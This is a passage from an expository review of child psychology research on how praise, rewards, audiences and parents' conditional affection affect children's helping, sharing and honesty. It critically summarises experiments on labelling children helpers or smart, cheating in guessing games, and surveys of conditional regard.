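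Christopher Bryan had already reported similar effects in adults. In *Motivating Voter Turnout by Invoking the Self* (2011), Bryan, Walton and colleagues gave people survey questions about either "being a voter" or "voting" in a coming election. Public records showed that turnout was 11 to 14 percentage points higher among those asked about "being a voter", a large effect for a change of wording.

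The voter finding was not replicated in a larger test. *A Field Experiment Shows That Subtle Linguistic Cues Might Not Affect Voter Behavior* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2016) found almost no difference in turnout between the two versions of the survey. Both versions also did less to raise turnout than a short, ordinary reminder to vote. Bryan and his colleagues objected that the test had used primary elections in which people had little reason to care about being a voter, and they later argued that the null result depended on how Gerber's team had analyzed the data. Gerber, Huber and Fang ran another experiment in 2018 to address objections to the first, and again found no effect.

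The research on adult voting shares a theory, a method and a lead researcher with the research on children, and the voting effect did not appear in the larger samples. That failure may not apply to children, because voting is very different from picking up crayons, and an adult who has skipped elections for years may be harder to influence than a four-year-old. Still, the result for children needs a large repeat of the same procedure before anyone bases classroom advice on it.

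### When the helper makes a mess

Young children who try to help often make things worse. Marjorie Rhodes, a psychologist at New York University, told Education Week (2018) that such setbacks are an everyday part of children's lives. None of the studies of children called helpful or tidy had looked at what happens after a setback. Henderlong and Lepper had pointed out this gap in 2002, and there was already some reason to worry about how setbacks would affect these children.

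Kamins and Dweck (1999), in *Person versus process praise and criticism*, had 64 kindergartners act out tasks that went well. Some children heard praise of themselves, such as "You're a good boy!", and others heard praise of the result or of how they did it, such as how hard they had tried. All the children then acted out a task that went wrong, and those praised for themselves reacted more helplessly than those praised for their effort. The researchers attribute this to contingent self-worth, in which a child feels worthwhile only while succeeding and so may take a failure as a sign of being bad.

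The study compared kinds of praise with one another, so it can't show that praising the child is worse than saying nothing. Henderlong and Lepper describe an experiment by Henderlong that included this comparison. Preschoolers who had finished some puzzles were told "You are a great puzzle-solver!", were complimented on their methods, or were told only that they had finished. All of them then failed at another puzzle. Several weeks later, in their own classrooms, the children praised for their methods showed the most interest in puzzles, but those called great puzzle-solvers still showed more than those who had heard no praise. In a similar experiment with older elementary pupils, praise of the person lowered girls' interest compared with no praise but did not change boys' interest.

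In *Asking Children to "Be Helpers" Can Backfire After Setbacks* (2020), Foster-Hanson, Cimpian, Rhodes and colleagues studied 139 four- and five-year-olds at a children's museum in Manhattan. Half the children heard that they could "help," and half heard that they could "be a helper." In the first study, the children used puppets to act out helping, which sometimes went wrong, as when the puppet knocked over a cup of crayons while tidying up. After these mishaps, children who had heard "be a helper" had more negative attitudes toward helping than children who had heard "help."

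In the second study, 75 children had real accidents that the researchers had arranged. An experimenter asked each child to put away a box of ping-pong balls, but the bottom of the box was loose and the balls fell all over the floor. A toy truck came apart as soon as the child picked it up. The experimenter stayed neutral and said something like "Oh well." Afterwards the children had three chances to help without being asked. The first two took some effort, such as going to another part of the room to put blocks into bags. The last was to pick up dropped crayons, which the child could then use.

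| | Which group helped more after the accidents |
|---|---|
| Two tasks that took effort | Children who had heard "help" |
| Picking up nearby crayons | Children who had heard "be a helper" |

Children who had heard the verb were about as likely to help with the hard tasks as with the easy one. Young (2018) reports in *Growth mindset doesn't only apply to learning* that, among children who helped with neither hard task, those who had heard the noun "helper" also rated their own helping ability lower. Young suggests that picking up the crayons may have been a quick and nearly certain way to restore a positive self-image.

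The pattern is suggestive, but the design allows other explanations. The crayons were useful to the child, so the would-be helpers may have been acting in their own interest. The easy task also came last, when they may have got over the accidents. Every child in the second study had accidents, so the study cannot show that the noun would have worked without them. The claim that failure turned a helpful word into a harmful one depends on comparing these children with those in Bryan's experiments, who did different tasks in a different laboratory.

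There was also no group that heard nothing about helping, so it is unclear whether the noun put children off or the verb encouraged them after a setback. The distinction hardly matters to a parent choosing between the two phrases, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether thinking of oneself as a helper does harm.

Most parents would probably say more than "Oh well." Young points out that a comforting remark, such as "That box was really tricky to carry," might reduce or remove the effect. A useful follow-up study would therefore vary what the adult says both before and after the accident.

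### When praise helps and when it harms

Henderlong and Lepper reviewed research on all kinds of praise, most of it for puzzles and schoolwork, and concluded that there is little point in asking whether praise in general is good for motivation. They think praise helps if children believe it and if it leads them to credit their success to something they can control. It should also leave children feeling that they acted freely, make them feel capable without ranking them against other children, and set a standard they can reach. The evidence is much stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

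Praise for a child's character is more likely to seem unbelievable than praise for an action, because it claims more. A boy whose mother calls him an angel may remember the cookies he stole that morning, but he cannot so easily dismiss "you carried that bag all the way home." However, Henderlong and Lepper admit that their ideas about sincerity are largely speculative, and children under about seven seem to take most compliments at face value. The compliment also worked on the fifth graders in the litter study, even though they evidently could have been tidier.

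A more serious concern is that character praise focuses on something a child cannot easily control. A child who spills the milk can try again more carefully, but she cannot decide to have been a different sort of person. Ability praise, such as "you are so smart," has the same weakness. Character praise may be a little safer, since people can choose to be helpful more easily than they can choose to be clever, but a four-year-old who has just dropped a box of ping-pong balls may not see helpfulness as a choice.

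The best evidence that praise can act like a reward comes from an experiment in which preschoolers drank kefir, a sour yogurt-like drink, over four weeks (Birch, Marlin and Rotter, 1984). Some earned snacks and movie tickets by drinking it. Others heard, "You're a really good taster." A control group got as many rewards, but not for drinking. By the end, the children who had drunk kefir for rewards or praise liked it less than at the start, while the control group liked it more. Henderlong and Lepper think the praise did harm partly because, after four weeks, the children had come to expect it.

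"You're a really good taster" also describes the child as well as what she did, so making praise personal doesn't prevent this problem. Grusec and Redler praised children once, when they had no reason to expect it. A father who calls his daughter a wonderful helper every time she sets the table is doing something closer to the kefir experiment, and his repeated praise may not have the same effect as a single remark.

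Controlling praise may also affect girls more than boys. In Kast and Connor's (1988) study of word-search puzzles, controlling praise reduced both boys' and girls' interest. When the praise combined information with pressure, girls still lost interest but boys did not. "I knew I could count on you to be my helper" contains both a compliment and a demand. If girls are more alert to the demand, the same sentence could affect girls and boys differently, though no one has shown that this happens with helping.

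For skilled tasks, Henderlong and Lepper recommend praise that describes what the child did well. In one study they cite, children sorted objects better after hearing "I like the way you are sorting by shape" than after "Great!" or no praise. That study measured performance, not later motivation. Descriptive praise might still encourage helping, because it can draw attention to the other person. For example, "Now he can play his game" gives a child who has sorted cards new information about the effect of her help, without implying what she must be like in future.

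Extravagant praise may do the opposite. A child who hears that nobody has ever been so kind may worry about having to be that kind every day. Comparisons carry a similar risk, because a girl praised as the most helpful in the class may later be outdone. Henderlong and Lepper think such comparisons matter little before age seven or eight, when children start using them to judge themselves. They also warn that nearly all of this research comes from the United States. Adults in Japan and China praise children less often, which may be partly why praise is effective there.

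Studies of mothers' praise at home have had conflicting results. In Grusec's 1991 study, four-year-olds whose mothers praised them more for kind acts were less kind, but the observational studies that Dewar cites found the reverse. None of these findings shows whether the praise or the behavior came first, or separates praise for the child from praise for the act.

### A motive to help or an image to protect

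Suppose a fourth child, Dan, joins Anna, Ben and Carla at the card-sorting task. His teacher has told him that he is a helper, and he sorts 15 cards to live up to that description. Ben also sorts 15, but he does it because he feels sorry for the sick boy. Their different motives should lead them to behave differently in other situations.

A test of anonymous giving can rule out a wish for approval, but it cannot show that character praise has made a child care more about other people. A child who wants to think of himself as a helper may give even when he is alone, because he will know whether he helped even if nobody else does.

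Letting somebody else sort the cards first would be more revealing. Ben should be pleased because the boy will have his game, but Dan may be disappointed because he has lost his chance to be the helper. Researchers could adapt the pupil measurements used with two-year-olds to check whether children who have heard character praise stay more aroused when another person helps instead of them.

Researchers could also have children choose between an easy task that is certain to succeed but of little use to anyone, and a task that the sick boy needs done but the child might fail at. Ben should choose the useful task more often than Dan. The would-be helpers at the museum behaved rather like Dan when they passed up the harder jobs and picked up the crayons, except that the crayons were also useful to the children themselves.

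A proper test would give children character praise, equally broad action praise, or no praise, and then arrange for half of each group to have an accident while helping. If character praise builds a motive to benefit others, children who heard it should choose the useful but risky task more often than unpraised children, even after an accident. If it mainly gives them an image to protect, they should help more while things go well but switch to the safe task after an accident.

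One motive could also follow the other. Dan may start out wanting to be a helper and, after helping for a while, notice how pleased people are and help for their sake. Researchers would have to follow children for months and repeat the choice between the safe task and the useful one to see this change. Grusec and Redler's delayed tests cannot separate the two motives, because a child who shares a pencil or draws a picture for the hospital runs almost no risk of failing.

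## Children told they are smart, and children who know they are watched

Dan, whose teacher called him a helper, can live up to that description only by helping, but a girl whose teacher calls her smart can look smart by cheating on a test. Several experiments have tested whether children praised for their ability will break a promise in order to keep looking smart. These experiments measure honesty rather than generosity, but a child who cares what others think of her may also share to make a good impression. Other researchers have therefore compared how much children give when somebody is watching with how much they give alone.

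### Peeking at the cards

In 2017, Li Zhao, Gail Heyman, Lulu Chen and Kang Lee published an experiment with 300 preschoolers in eastern China, half of them three years old and half five. The Association for Psychological Science's *Praising Kids’ Smarts May Lead to Cheating* describes the game, in which children guessed whether the number on a hidden card was above or below six. The researchers randomly assigned the children to three groups. During practice, the experimenter told one group "You are so smart," told another "You did very well this time," and gave the third no praise.

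The real game had six rounds, with a prize for children who guessed well enough. The researchers rigged the first five rounds so that every child won two and then lost three. The experimenter then had the child promise not to peek and left the room for a minute while a hidden camera recorded whether the child got up or leaned over to see the card. Hinton (2017) reports in *Praising a Preschooler for Being Smart Can Backfire, International Study Finds* that 60 percent of the children praised for being smart peeked, compared with 41 percent of those praised for doing well and 40 percent of those who had heard no praise.

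If each group had about 100 children, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap in cheating between the "smart" and unpraised groups runs from about 6 to 34 percentage points. The effect is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than 20 points. It appeared at both ages, and UC San Diego's *Kids Praised for Being Smart Are More Likely to Cheat* reports that it was the same for boys and girls. Praise for doing well did not affect cheating, just as thanks and praise had not affected how often toddlers picked up dropped objects.

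Zhao and her colleagues think children who hear that they are smart feel pressure to keep performing well, even if they have to cheat. This is plausible, but a guessing game may exaggerate the problem. A child who has lost three rounds in a row can't work out what is on a hidden card by thinking harder, so peeking is the only sure way to win. The two compliments, "you are so smart" and "you did very well this time," also differ in more than one way, since only the second is limited to a single occasion.

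Later experiments, published in the *Journal of Educational Psychology* in 2026, used a short test instead of a guessing game. The University of Wollongong's *Telling a young child they are ‘smart’ seems like a good idea* describes how 210 Chinese children aged five and six first succeeded at an easy counting task. In one experiment, an adult then gave each child one of four explanations for this success. In a second, the adult gave none. All the children then took the test and had a chance to cheat while the adult was out of the room.

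| Adult's explanation for the earlier success | Children who cheated |
|---|---|
| The child was smart | 64.3% |
| The child was lucky | 38.1% |
| The child worked hard | 35.7% |
| The task was easy | 21.4% |
| No explanation (second experiment) | 35.7% |

These percentages fit groups of 42, in which 27 children cheated after being told they were smart and 15 after being told they had worked hard. Praising effort made children no more honest than saying nothing, so these results support praising effort instead of ability only as a way to avoid the extra cheating that followed praise for being smart. Children who were told the task was easy cheated least, perhaps because success at an easy task gave them nothing to live up to. However, nine of those 42 children cheated, compared with 15 of the 42 praised for effort, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

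The new experiments make it less likely that the 2017 result was specific to guessing cards. But being smart was again the only explanation that described a lasting trait of the child, so a compliment about another lasting trait might have had the same effect.

### A reputation for being smart and a reputation for being good

In a companion study, *Telling young children they have a reputation for being smart promotes cheating*, the 2017 team ran two experiments with 323 children aged three and five. In the first, the researchers told some children that they had a reputation for being smart. They told others that they had a reputation for cleanliness, according to Science News' *Telling children they're smart could tempt them to cheat*, and told a third group nothing about their reputation. The children with a reputation for being smart cheated more than either of the other groups.

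A reputation for cleanliness is also lasting and flattering, but winning a card game does not support it. The result therefore suggests that children cheat when winning would support what others think of them. It also shows that the compliment can have this effect without following a success, because the children had not yet done anything clever.

A reputation for being good can make children more honest. Fu, Heyman and colleagues (2016) ran three experiments with 361 preschoolers. The experimenter told some of them that their classmates had praised them, in words such as "they told me you're a good kid." By age five, these children cheated less in a guessing game than children who had heard nothing about their reputation. They did so even though nobody was watching and cheating would have helped them win.

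Children in both sets of experiments may have wanted to live up to what they had heard, which would have encouraged peeking in one set and discouraged it in the other. Peeking can help a child win and so look smart to an adult who has not seen her do it. But it also breaks a rule, so a child who thinks of herself as good, or wants others to, has a reason not to peek.

This may also explain why a reputation for being smart affected even three-year-olds, while a reputation for being good made children more honest only by age five. The prize already tempts a child to peek, and wanting to look smart adds to that temptation. To live up to a reputation for being good, a child has to resist it, and a three-year-old may care about her reputation without having the self-control to protect it.

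Adults can also give children something to live up to without mentioning the children's character. The Sector's *Trust is a must* describes field experiments with 328 kindergarteners. Children were less likely to cheat on a counting test if the adult giving it had earlier shown trust in them.

There is reasonable evidence that ability praise makes children care about appearances, but it is less clear that a good reputation gives them a conscience. The "smart" children broke a promise as soon as they were alone, and they may have done so to look smart, since the experimenter was going to come back and see how they had done. If nobody were ever going to find out the result, a child who only wanted to look smart would have no reason to cheat, except perhaps to win the prize, while a child who wanted to believe that she was smart might still peek.

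The honesty of the "good" children is harder to explain by concern for appearances alone. If they had cared only about what their classmates thought and had been sure that nobody could find out, they would have known that peeking would not hurt their reputation. Either they were not sure, or they also wanted to see themselves as good. The experiments do not show that the effect would last, because an adult had only just told the children about their reputation. For stronger evidence of internalization, researchers would have to test the children weeks later, with a stranger who had never heard that they were good.

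### Permission to deceive

A remark about being good may also work simply by reminding children that cheating is wrong. An experiment from Singapore suggests that such reminders can have a strong effect, even when the adult means to do the opposite. In *The Permission Paradox* (2026), Chadmen Tan, Xiao Pan Ding and Gail Heyman gave children permission to deceive, expecting this to make them deceive more.

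*Children are less likely to use deception after being given permission* (Hedrih, 2026) describes studies of 279 children between three and almost seven years old. Each child hid a sticker under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were closed. The experimenter then asked where it was and always lifted the cup the child pointed to. If the cup was empty, the child kept the sticker. Before the main game, the experimenter told half the children in the first study that it was usually bad to give someone the wrong answer, but that in this game they could say whatever they wanted to win.

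Children who had permission deceived the experimenter less often than those who had heard nothing about it. In the second study, with 99 children, the researchers' planned analysis found no reliable difference. One appeared only when they accounted for how often each child had deceived the experimenter during practice. They therefore committed in advance to this second analysis for a third study of 56 children, which again found less deception among those with permission. The third study makes the finding more credible, but it was small. Both groups still deceived the experimenter in 60 to 80 percent of rounds.

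The researchers suggest that the word "bad" made children think about the rule against lying, or that children suspected a secret test of their honesty. Hedrih offers a non-moral explanation, that a child who hears an opponent mention lying may decide the opponent expects a lie and try to win by telling the truth. But the experimenter believed the children every time, so a child who tried this would have lost her sticker and had good reason to change tactics.

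The other two explanations are harder to separate, because every child who had permission to give wrong answers also heard that they are usually bad. Researchers could tell one group only that wrong answers are bad and another only that the rules allow them. If hearing that wrong answers are bad reduced deception by itself, that reminder would be enough to explain the result. If permission alone reduced it, children might be trying to work out what the adult really wanted. Either way, children do not necessarily take an adult's words about honesty at face value, and the same could be true of a compliment.

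### Stealing and sharing in front of another child

Children also respond to being watched when nobody has told them about their reputation. In *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations* (2012), Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello gave each of 96 German children close to their fifth birthday a sheet with outlines to fill with matching stickers. A sheet for an unknown child who would play later lay next to it.

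Half the children were missing a star sticker and could complete their sheet only by taking one from the other child's sheet. The other half got a spare star, which they could take home or leave for the other child, who had none. In each task, 24 children were alone and 24 had another child watching from a meter and a half away. Every child played three times.

Children who were alone stole in 24 percent of trials, compared with 4 percent for those who were watched. They gave away the spare star in 11 percent of trials when alone and 28 percent when watched. The difference in stealing was statistically significant (*p* = .02), but the difference in sharing was not (*p* = .07), even though the researchers used a lenient test that counts only differences in the direction they had predicted.

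The researchers chose a child as the watcher so that fear of an adult could not explain the results. But the watchers were nearly a year older than the children they watched and went to the same day-care center, so a child who stole might have worried that the watcher would tell a teacher. The sharing task avoids this problem because nobody gets into trouble for keeping a spare sticker, but the evidence from that task was weaker.

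Leimgruber, Shaw and colleagues (2012), in *Young Children Are More Generous When Others Are Aware of Their Actions*, found a clearer effect on generosity. They asked 32 American five-year-olds to choose whether a classmate would get one sticker or four. The child choosing received the same number of stickers either way.

The researchers varied what the classmate knew. For half the children, a large screen hid the classmate from view. The stickers came in clear containers in some rounds and opaque ones in others. The child choosing always knew what each container held, but a classmate could not see into the opaque ones and so did not know what she might have missed. The table shows how often children chose to give four stickers.

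| | Clear containers | Opaque containers |
|---|---|---|
| Classmate could see | 67% | 30% |
| Classmate behind screen | 30% | 14% |

If the children had chosen at random, they would have given four stickers half the time. They gave four reliably more often than that only when the classmate could see everything. In the other three situations they usually gave one sticker, although giving four would not have left them with fewer stickers themselves.

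Children may feel more sympathy for a classmate they can see, but sympathy would not explain why they were so much less generous with opaque containers even when the classmate was in full view. Leimgruber and colleagues also consider whether children wanted to avoid seeing a disappointed face. This explanation is harder to dismiss than they suggest, because a classmate who doesn't know she could have had four stickers has less reason to look disappointed with one.

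Neither account easily explains why children were still somewhat more generous with clear containers when the screen kept the classmate from seeing the containers. The difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = .046) and may be due to chance. It could also mean that children give more when they can see the stickers and do not have to remember which container holds four.

The way the adults presented the task probably contributed to the low rates of giving. They called it a game and told the children that stickers were points toward a prize. Some children may have been trying to beat their classmate, and stopped only when she would have noticed. In that case, being seen made the children less mean rather than more generous. A less competitive task might have produced more private giving, so these results may understate how kind five-year-olds are in private.

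The audience can be an adult, or someone who isn't in the room. In a study of 42 five-year-olds, *The Effect of Direct and Indirect Monitoring on Generosity Among Preschoolers*, Fujii, Takagishi and colleagues (2015) found that children shared more when the experimenter watched them than when they saw a picture of flowers on a screen. A picture of staring eyes had no reliable effect. In *Concern for Group Reputation Increases Prosociality in Young Children*, five-year-olds shared more when their donations were public, and also when only their group's total was public and nobody could tell who had given what. The Association for Psychological Science reported in *Children Will Wait to Impress Others* that children waited almost twice as long for a treat if they had heard that their teacher would find out how long they lasted.

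Wanting to look kind can also make children dishonest. *Children Cheat to Return a Favor* describes a card game in which children could falsely claim to have guessed a number correctly. They cheated more often for a child they didn't know than for themselves, but only when others could see that the child had benefited.

### Claiming to have given more

Children can also exaggerate how much they shared instead of sharing more. Klafka and Liszkowski (2021), in *The Emergence of Lying for Reputational Concerns in 5-Year-Olds*, gave each of 55 German five-year-olds ten small containers with a sticker in each. While the experimenter was out of the room, the children decided how many to keep and how many to put in a bag for a child who had none. In one group the stickers belonged to the child alone, and in the other they belonged to a team that the child had joined by choosing a red or blue cap.

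Two other children then asked how many stickers the child or the team had donated, in what looked like a video call but was a recording. The participants talked to the recorded children quite naturally. Afterwards, the experimenter opened the bags and asked the child to recall the real number, so that the researchers could tell lies from mistakes.

The main analysis covered 30 children who remembered correctly and had given a number to at least one caller. On average, they had donated 2.73 stickers and claimed to have donated 3.58. They exaggerated about as much for their team as for themselves, and about as much to callers from their team as to other callers.

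The average exaggeration was less than one sticker (*d* = 0.38), and many children told the truth. A bigger concern is that more than a third of the children failed the memory check. Some may have counted poorly, and others may have stuck to a lie they had already told. Excluding them probably did not create the effect, because it was just as clear when the researchers included everyone who had given a number.

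Klafka and Liszkowski asked how many of ten candies a child in a story should give away in public. The average answer was 3.61, almost exactly the number the children said they had given away. The children seem to have known what amount other people would consider decent, given rather less, and reported the decent amount.

Yet 87 percent of the children donated at least one sticker when they could have kept all ten. This is evidence that children have some wish to give without an audience, but the donation was not completely private, because the experimenter came back to collect the bags and a child might have guessed that she would look inside.

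### When concern for reputation begins

Psychologists used to think that children did not care about their reputation until about age eight. Their evidence came mostly from interviews, in which younger children could not explain why someone might want to make a good impression. The sticker experiments show that children adjust their behavior to an audience by age five, well before they can describe what they are doing. Leimgruber and colleagues suggest that even adults often do this without thinking.

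Five-year-olds also seem to lie about their own generosity before they expect other people to. In *Being honest won’t pay*, seven-year-olds had begun to predict that others would lie for their reputation, but five-year-olds had not. By age eight, according to Klafka and Liszkowski, children suspect that someone who gives presents in public may want credit for it. Some children of that age also deny their own good deeds to seem modest.

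The evidence for children younger than five is weaker. In the cheating experiments, three-year-olds reacted to hearing that they had a reputation for being smart, and in *Early Reputation Management* they were more generous after seeing pictures of eyes. But Fujii and colleagues found that pictures of eyes had no reliable effect on five-year-olds, who should, if anything, care more about reputation than three-year-olds do. Three-year-olds probably care somewhat about what others think of them, but no one has shown that this strongly affects their everyday sharing.

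Toddlers at 18 months helped about as much when the adult who needed help could not see them, so concern for reputation is unlikely to be the original reason children help. By age five, children are generous partly to win approval, which is an extrinsic motive even when nobody offers a tangible reward. In many sharing experiments, an adult or the recipient was watching, so the results probably overstate how much preschoolers would give in private.

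Groups with the same audience can still be compared. In the first study of marble sharing, the puppet was present for every child, so its presence alone cannot explain why children who had received gifts shared less than the others. But an audience could hide some of a reward's harm. If a prize weakens a girl's wish to share but not her wish to look generous, she might share as much as a girl who never got a prize while the experimenter is beside her. The difference would appear only when each girl was alone.

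How much children give in private depends heavily on the task, so these results don't measure how much of their generosity is for show. Five-year-olds gave up a spare star in only 11 percent of trials when alone, but nearly nine in ten gave away at least one of their ten stickers. Children with ten stickers could give one away and keep nine, while those with a single spare star could only keep it or give it up.

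## Children whose parents give affection for good behavior

Five-year-olds share more when another child is watching, and most children presumably care more about their parents' affection than about a playmate's opinion. Some parents give more affection than usual because a child behaves as they wish, or less because the child does not, which psychologists call conditional regard. A father who says "that was kind" when his daughter shares her crayons has praised what she did. But if he turns cold when she refuses to share, she may conclude that he loves her only when she is kind.

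Psychologists have long disagreed about this practice. Sears, Maccoby and Levin argued in 1957 that withdrawing love was an effective way to teach children good behavior. Carl Rogers had argued a few years earlier that conditional affection damages children's self-esteem. In *The Emotional Costs of Parents' Conditional Regard*, Assor, Roth and Deci (2004) tested whether both claims could be right.

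In the main study, 110 Israeli university students rated statements about whether their mothers' and fathers' affection had depended on four kinds of behavior. For helping, they rated whether a parent had shown them more affection or approval than usual when they were considerate toward others. For schoolwork, they rated whether they would have lost much of a parent's affection by doing badly. The other statements were about hiding fear or anger and practicing hard at sports.

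The students also reported how often they had done each of these things in the past year, and whether they did them by choice or because of inner pressure. One statement about pressure described feeling that something inside "forces or compels" them to be overly sensitive to other people's needs. Two to three weeks earlier or later, they rated the anger they had often felt toward each parent while growing up. The table shows how these answers correlated with conditional regard, first for mothers and then for fathers.

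| Behavior the parent wanted | Inner pressure | Sense of choice | Doing the behavior | Resentment of that parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping and consideration | .53, .38 | .00, −.07 | .16, .15 | .36, .13 |
| Hiding negative emotions | .51, .32 | −.25, −.29 | .20, .32 | .44, .46 |
| Schoolwork | .15, .35 | −.26, −.03 | −.06, .05 | .51, .32 |
| Sports | .20, .21 | −.05, .06 | .19, .21 | .40, .32 |

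Students whose parents had made affection depend on helping, a practice called conditional regard, felt much more pressure to help, and the study is reasonable evidence of this association. They helped only slightly more often. The evidence that conditional regard is associated with more helping is weak because, with 110 students, the true correlation between mothers' conditional regard and helping could plausibly lie between about −.03 and .34.

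The emotional harm linked to helping was also more limited than the paper's title suggests. Students whose mothers had used conditional regard to encourage helping had less stable self-esteem (*r* = .26). But they felt hardly any more guilt or shame than other students about letting someone down, and their satisfaction after being considerate lasted about as long.

Assor and colleagues think that conditional regard makes children help out of pressure and weakens their freely chosen reasons for helping. They cite their finding that, after adjusting for inner pressure, students who reported more conditional regard helped less, though they acknowledge that this reversal could be a statistical artifact. Their table also gives little support to the claim about freely chosen reasons, because conditional regard had almost no relationship with students' sense of choice about helping.

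### Helping for the sake of one's image

The 2004 study measured how often students helped, but not what they wanted from helping. In *Perceived Parental Conditional Regard and Autonomy Support*, Roth (2008) used statements about two ways of helping to question 133 students. Some described helping for one's image, such as "I only help someone else if others know about it." Others described paying attention to the other person, such as wanting to know how he would like to be helped.

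Roth also asked the students whether their parents had explained why helping mattered, and had tried to understand why their child hadn't helped a friend. Psychologists call this approach autonomy support. The students answered the questions about their parents two weeks before the ones about themselves.

| Parent's approach | Helping for one's image (mothers, fathers) | Attention to the other person (mothers, fathers) |
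|---|---|---|
| Conditional regard | .32, .27 | .03, .02 |
| Autonomy support | −.10, −.18 | .16, .23 |

Students who reported more conditional regard from their parents were more concerned with appearances when they helped, but no less attentive to the person they were helping. Helping for appearances and helping with attention to the other person were almost unrelated (*r* = −.08), so a student could score high on both. In a separate pilot study of 146 students, however, those who reported more conditional regard also reported feeling less concern for people in need.

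Parents who make their affection conditional may also be colder in general, and coldness could explain the results. Students in Roth's study who reported more conditional regard did describe their parents as less warm (*r* = −.35 for mothers), but the main pattern remained when Roth took warmth into account. A weakness of the study is that the statements about freely chosen helping and those about attention to the other person both mentioned respecting that person's wishes. The two sets of answers may therefore partly measure the same thing, which would make it look as if a sense of choice leads people to help more attentively.

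Few of these students seem to have experienced much conditional regard. Their average rating was 1.55 for mothers, compared with 3.43 for autonomy support.

### Thirty-one samples, mostly of teenagers and students

*Parental conditional regard* (Haines and Schutte, 2022), the most recent meta-analysis on the topic, combined 31 samples with 11,404 participants. On average, conditional regard correlated .33 with inner pressure to do what the parents wanted and .29 with self-esteem that depends on success. It correlated .22 with depressive symptoms and −.24 with the quality of relationships with parents, friends or partners.

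Some of the studies distinguished between parents who gave extra affection for good behavior and parents who withdrew it for bad behavior. The averages for each are below.

| | Giving extra affection | Withdrawing affection |
|---|---|---|
| Inner pressure | .33 | .20 |
| Self-esteem that depends on success | .29 | .30 |
| Depressive symptoms | .07 | .40 |
| Quality of relationships | −.22 | −.27 |

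Giving extra affection and withdrawing it differed reliably in their links to inner pressure and depressive symptoms. Withdrawing affection seems to be more harmful, although the figures for depression come from only three correlations each. Children may take extra affection as encouragement and try hard to earn it, but if their parents turn cold, they may feel rejected and resent them. Roth, Assor and colleagues found the same link between withdrawn affection and resentment among Israeli ninth-graders in *The Emotional and Academic Consequences of Parental Conditional Regard*.

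The average correlation between parents' conditional regard for helping and inner pressure was .40, the highest for any kind of behavior. This average doesn't independently confirm the two studies of Israeli students, because all four correlations in it come from those studies. Conditional regard for helping was not reliably related to the quality of relationships (*r* = −.11), while conditional regard for schoolwork was (*r* = −.29). Children can usually be considerate if they try, but not all of them can get good grades, so affection that depends on grades may be harder to keep.

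Nearly all of this evidence comes from people describing their parents and themselves once or over a few weeks, often years after the events. A student who is unhappy today may remember her mother as colder than she was. As with parents' material rewards, the child's own behavior or shared genes could also explain the link. Haines and Schutte raise both possibilities and note that few studies have followed children over time or tried to change what parents do.

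Asking parents would not solve the problem of memory, because researchers define conditional regard by what the child perceives. A mother who loves her son whatever he does still counts as using it if he believes her love depends on his behavior. This definition makes sense if the child's belief causes the harm, but studies must measure the mother's actual behavior separately to show how it affects her son.

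In one part of the 2004 research, Assor and colleagues did use two informants. They asked 124 mothers whether their own parents' affection had depended on schoolwork, and separately asked the mothers' daughters the same question about the mothers. The daughters' answers correlated .21 with the mothers' answers about the grandmothers and .36 with their answers about the grandfathers. One person's gloomy memories cannot explain these correlations between two people's answers, though a family resemblance in temperament could.

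### How an outside rule becomes a child's own reason

Conditional regard is a central case for self-determination theory, the broader theory of motivation that includes Deci and Ryan's cognitive evaluation theory. In *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits*, Deci and Ryan (2000) argue that everyone is born with three psychological needs: to feel that their actions are freely chosen and their own (autonomy), to feel able to do things well (competence), and to feel close to and accepted by the people who matter to them (relatedness).

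Parents usually help children meet all three needs. But a boy who must be generous to be loved has to give up some of his freedom to protect his relationship with his parents. According to the theory, he will probably do what they want without coming to value it.

The theory distinguishes four kinds of reasons a child may have for following a rule she did not make. Suppose seven-year-old Emma shares her crayons with her younger brother.

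Under external regulation, Emma shares because her father will give her a treat if she does or take the crayons away if she does not, so she stops sharing when he leaves the room.

Under introjected regulation, or introjection, Emma shares the crayons even when her father is out, because she would feel like a bad person if she kept them to herself. She has taken in his rule without accepting it as her own, and now puts the pressure on herself. The measures of inner pressure in the student surveys were meant to detect this. Emma may push crayons on her brother even when he would rather be left alone, because she needs to share to avoid feeling bad.

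Under identified regulation, Emma shares her crayons because she thinks it is important that her brother can draw too. She might prefer to keep them, but sharing feels like her own decision.

Under integrated regulation, this belief fits with the other things she cares about, such as being fair to her friends and looking after her belongings. She can then weigh these concerns against each other. If her brother keeps snapping the crayons, she can lend him an old one without feeling that she has failed.

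The first two kinds of regulation count as controlled and the last two as autonomous. A child does not have to go through them in order and can have several at once. In Roth's study, students' inner pressure to help was almost unrelated to their sense of choice (*r* = .04), so some presumably felt both.

Carla would rather play but sorts cards because she thinks people ought to help, which is an example of identified regulation. Dan sorts them to live up to his teacher's description of him. If he would feel worthless for falling short of it, his motivation is closer to introjection.

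### Why moral motives are not intrinsic

None of Emma's four reasons for sharing is intrinsic, because none of them is that sharing is fun. Self-determination theory treats even the most mature moral motive as extrinsic motivation that a person has fully internalized. This view is useful because morality often requires people to do tedious things or make sacrifices, and a person who was kind only when she enjoyed it would not do so reliably.

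Under this classification, researchers who say that rewards undermine "intrinsic" helping should mean that rewards reduce autonomous motivation, not necessarily enjoyment. The three-year-olds who evened up their marbles may have been acting on a sense of fairness, and the schoolchildren who sorted paper for the hospital were doing a dull job. If gifts and toys weakened such motives, then in the theory's terms they moved children from "I think this matters" toward "I do this for the toy."

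That version of the claim has less evidence than the original. The large meta-analyses were not about values. The helping experiments did not measure whether children felt that helping was their own choice, so they cannot show that a reward reduced autonomous motivation.

The theory also implies that a parent who wants to strengthen intrinsic motivation might try to make helping fun, while one who wants a child to internalize a value should help the child see why it matters, even if helping is not fun.

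### Giving a reason, acknowledging feelings and avoiding pressure

Deci, Eghrari and colleagues (1994), in *Facilitating Internalization*, tested which kinds of instruction help people take on a dull activity as their own. They had college students press a key whenever a spot of light appeared on a computer screen. They varied whether the experimenter gave a sensible reason for the task, whether he acknowledged that it wasn't much fun, and whether he spoke of choice or of what the students "should" do.

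Afterwards, the students could continue with the task or do something else. Those whose instructions had included more of the three supportive elements spent more time on the task. Among these students, the ones who continued tended to say that they felt free and found the task useful, while among students who had received little support, the ones who continued tended not to say so. The researchers took this as a sign of introjection, in which people keep doing something without believing in it.

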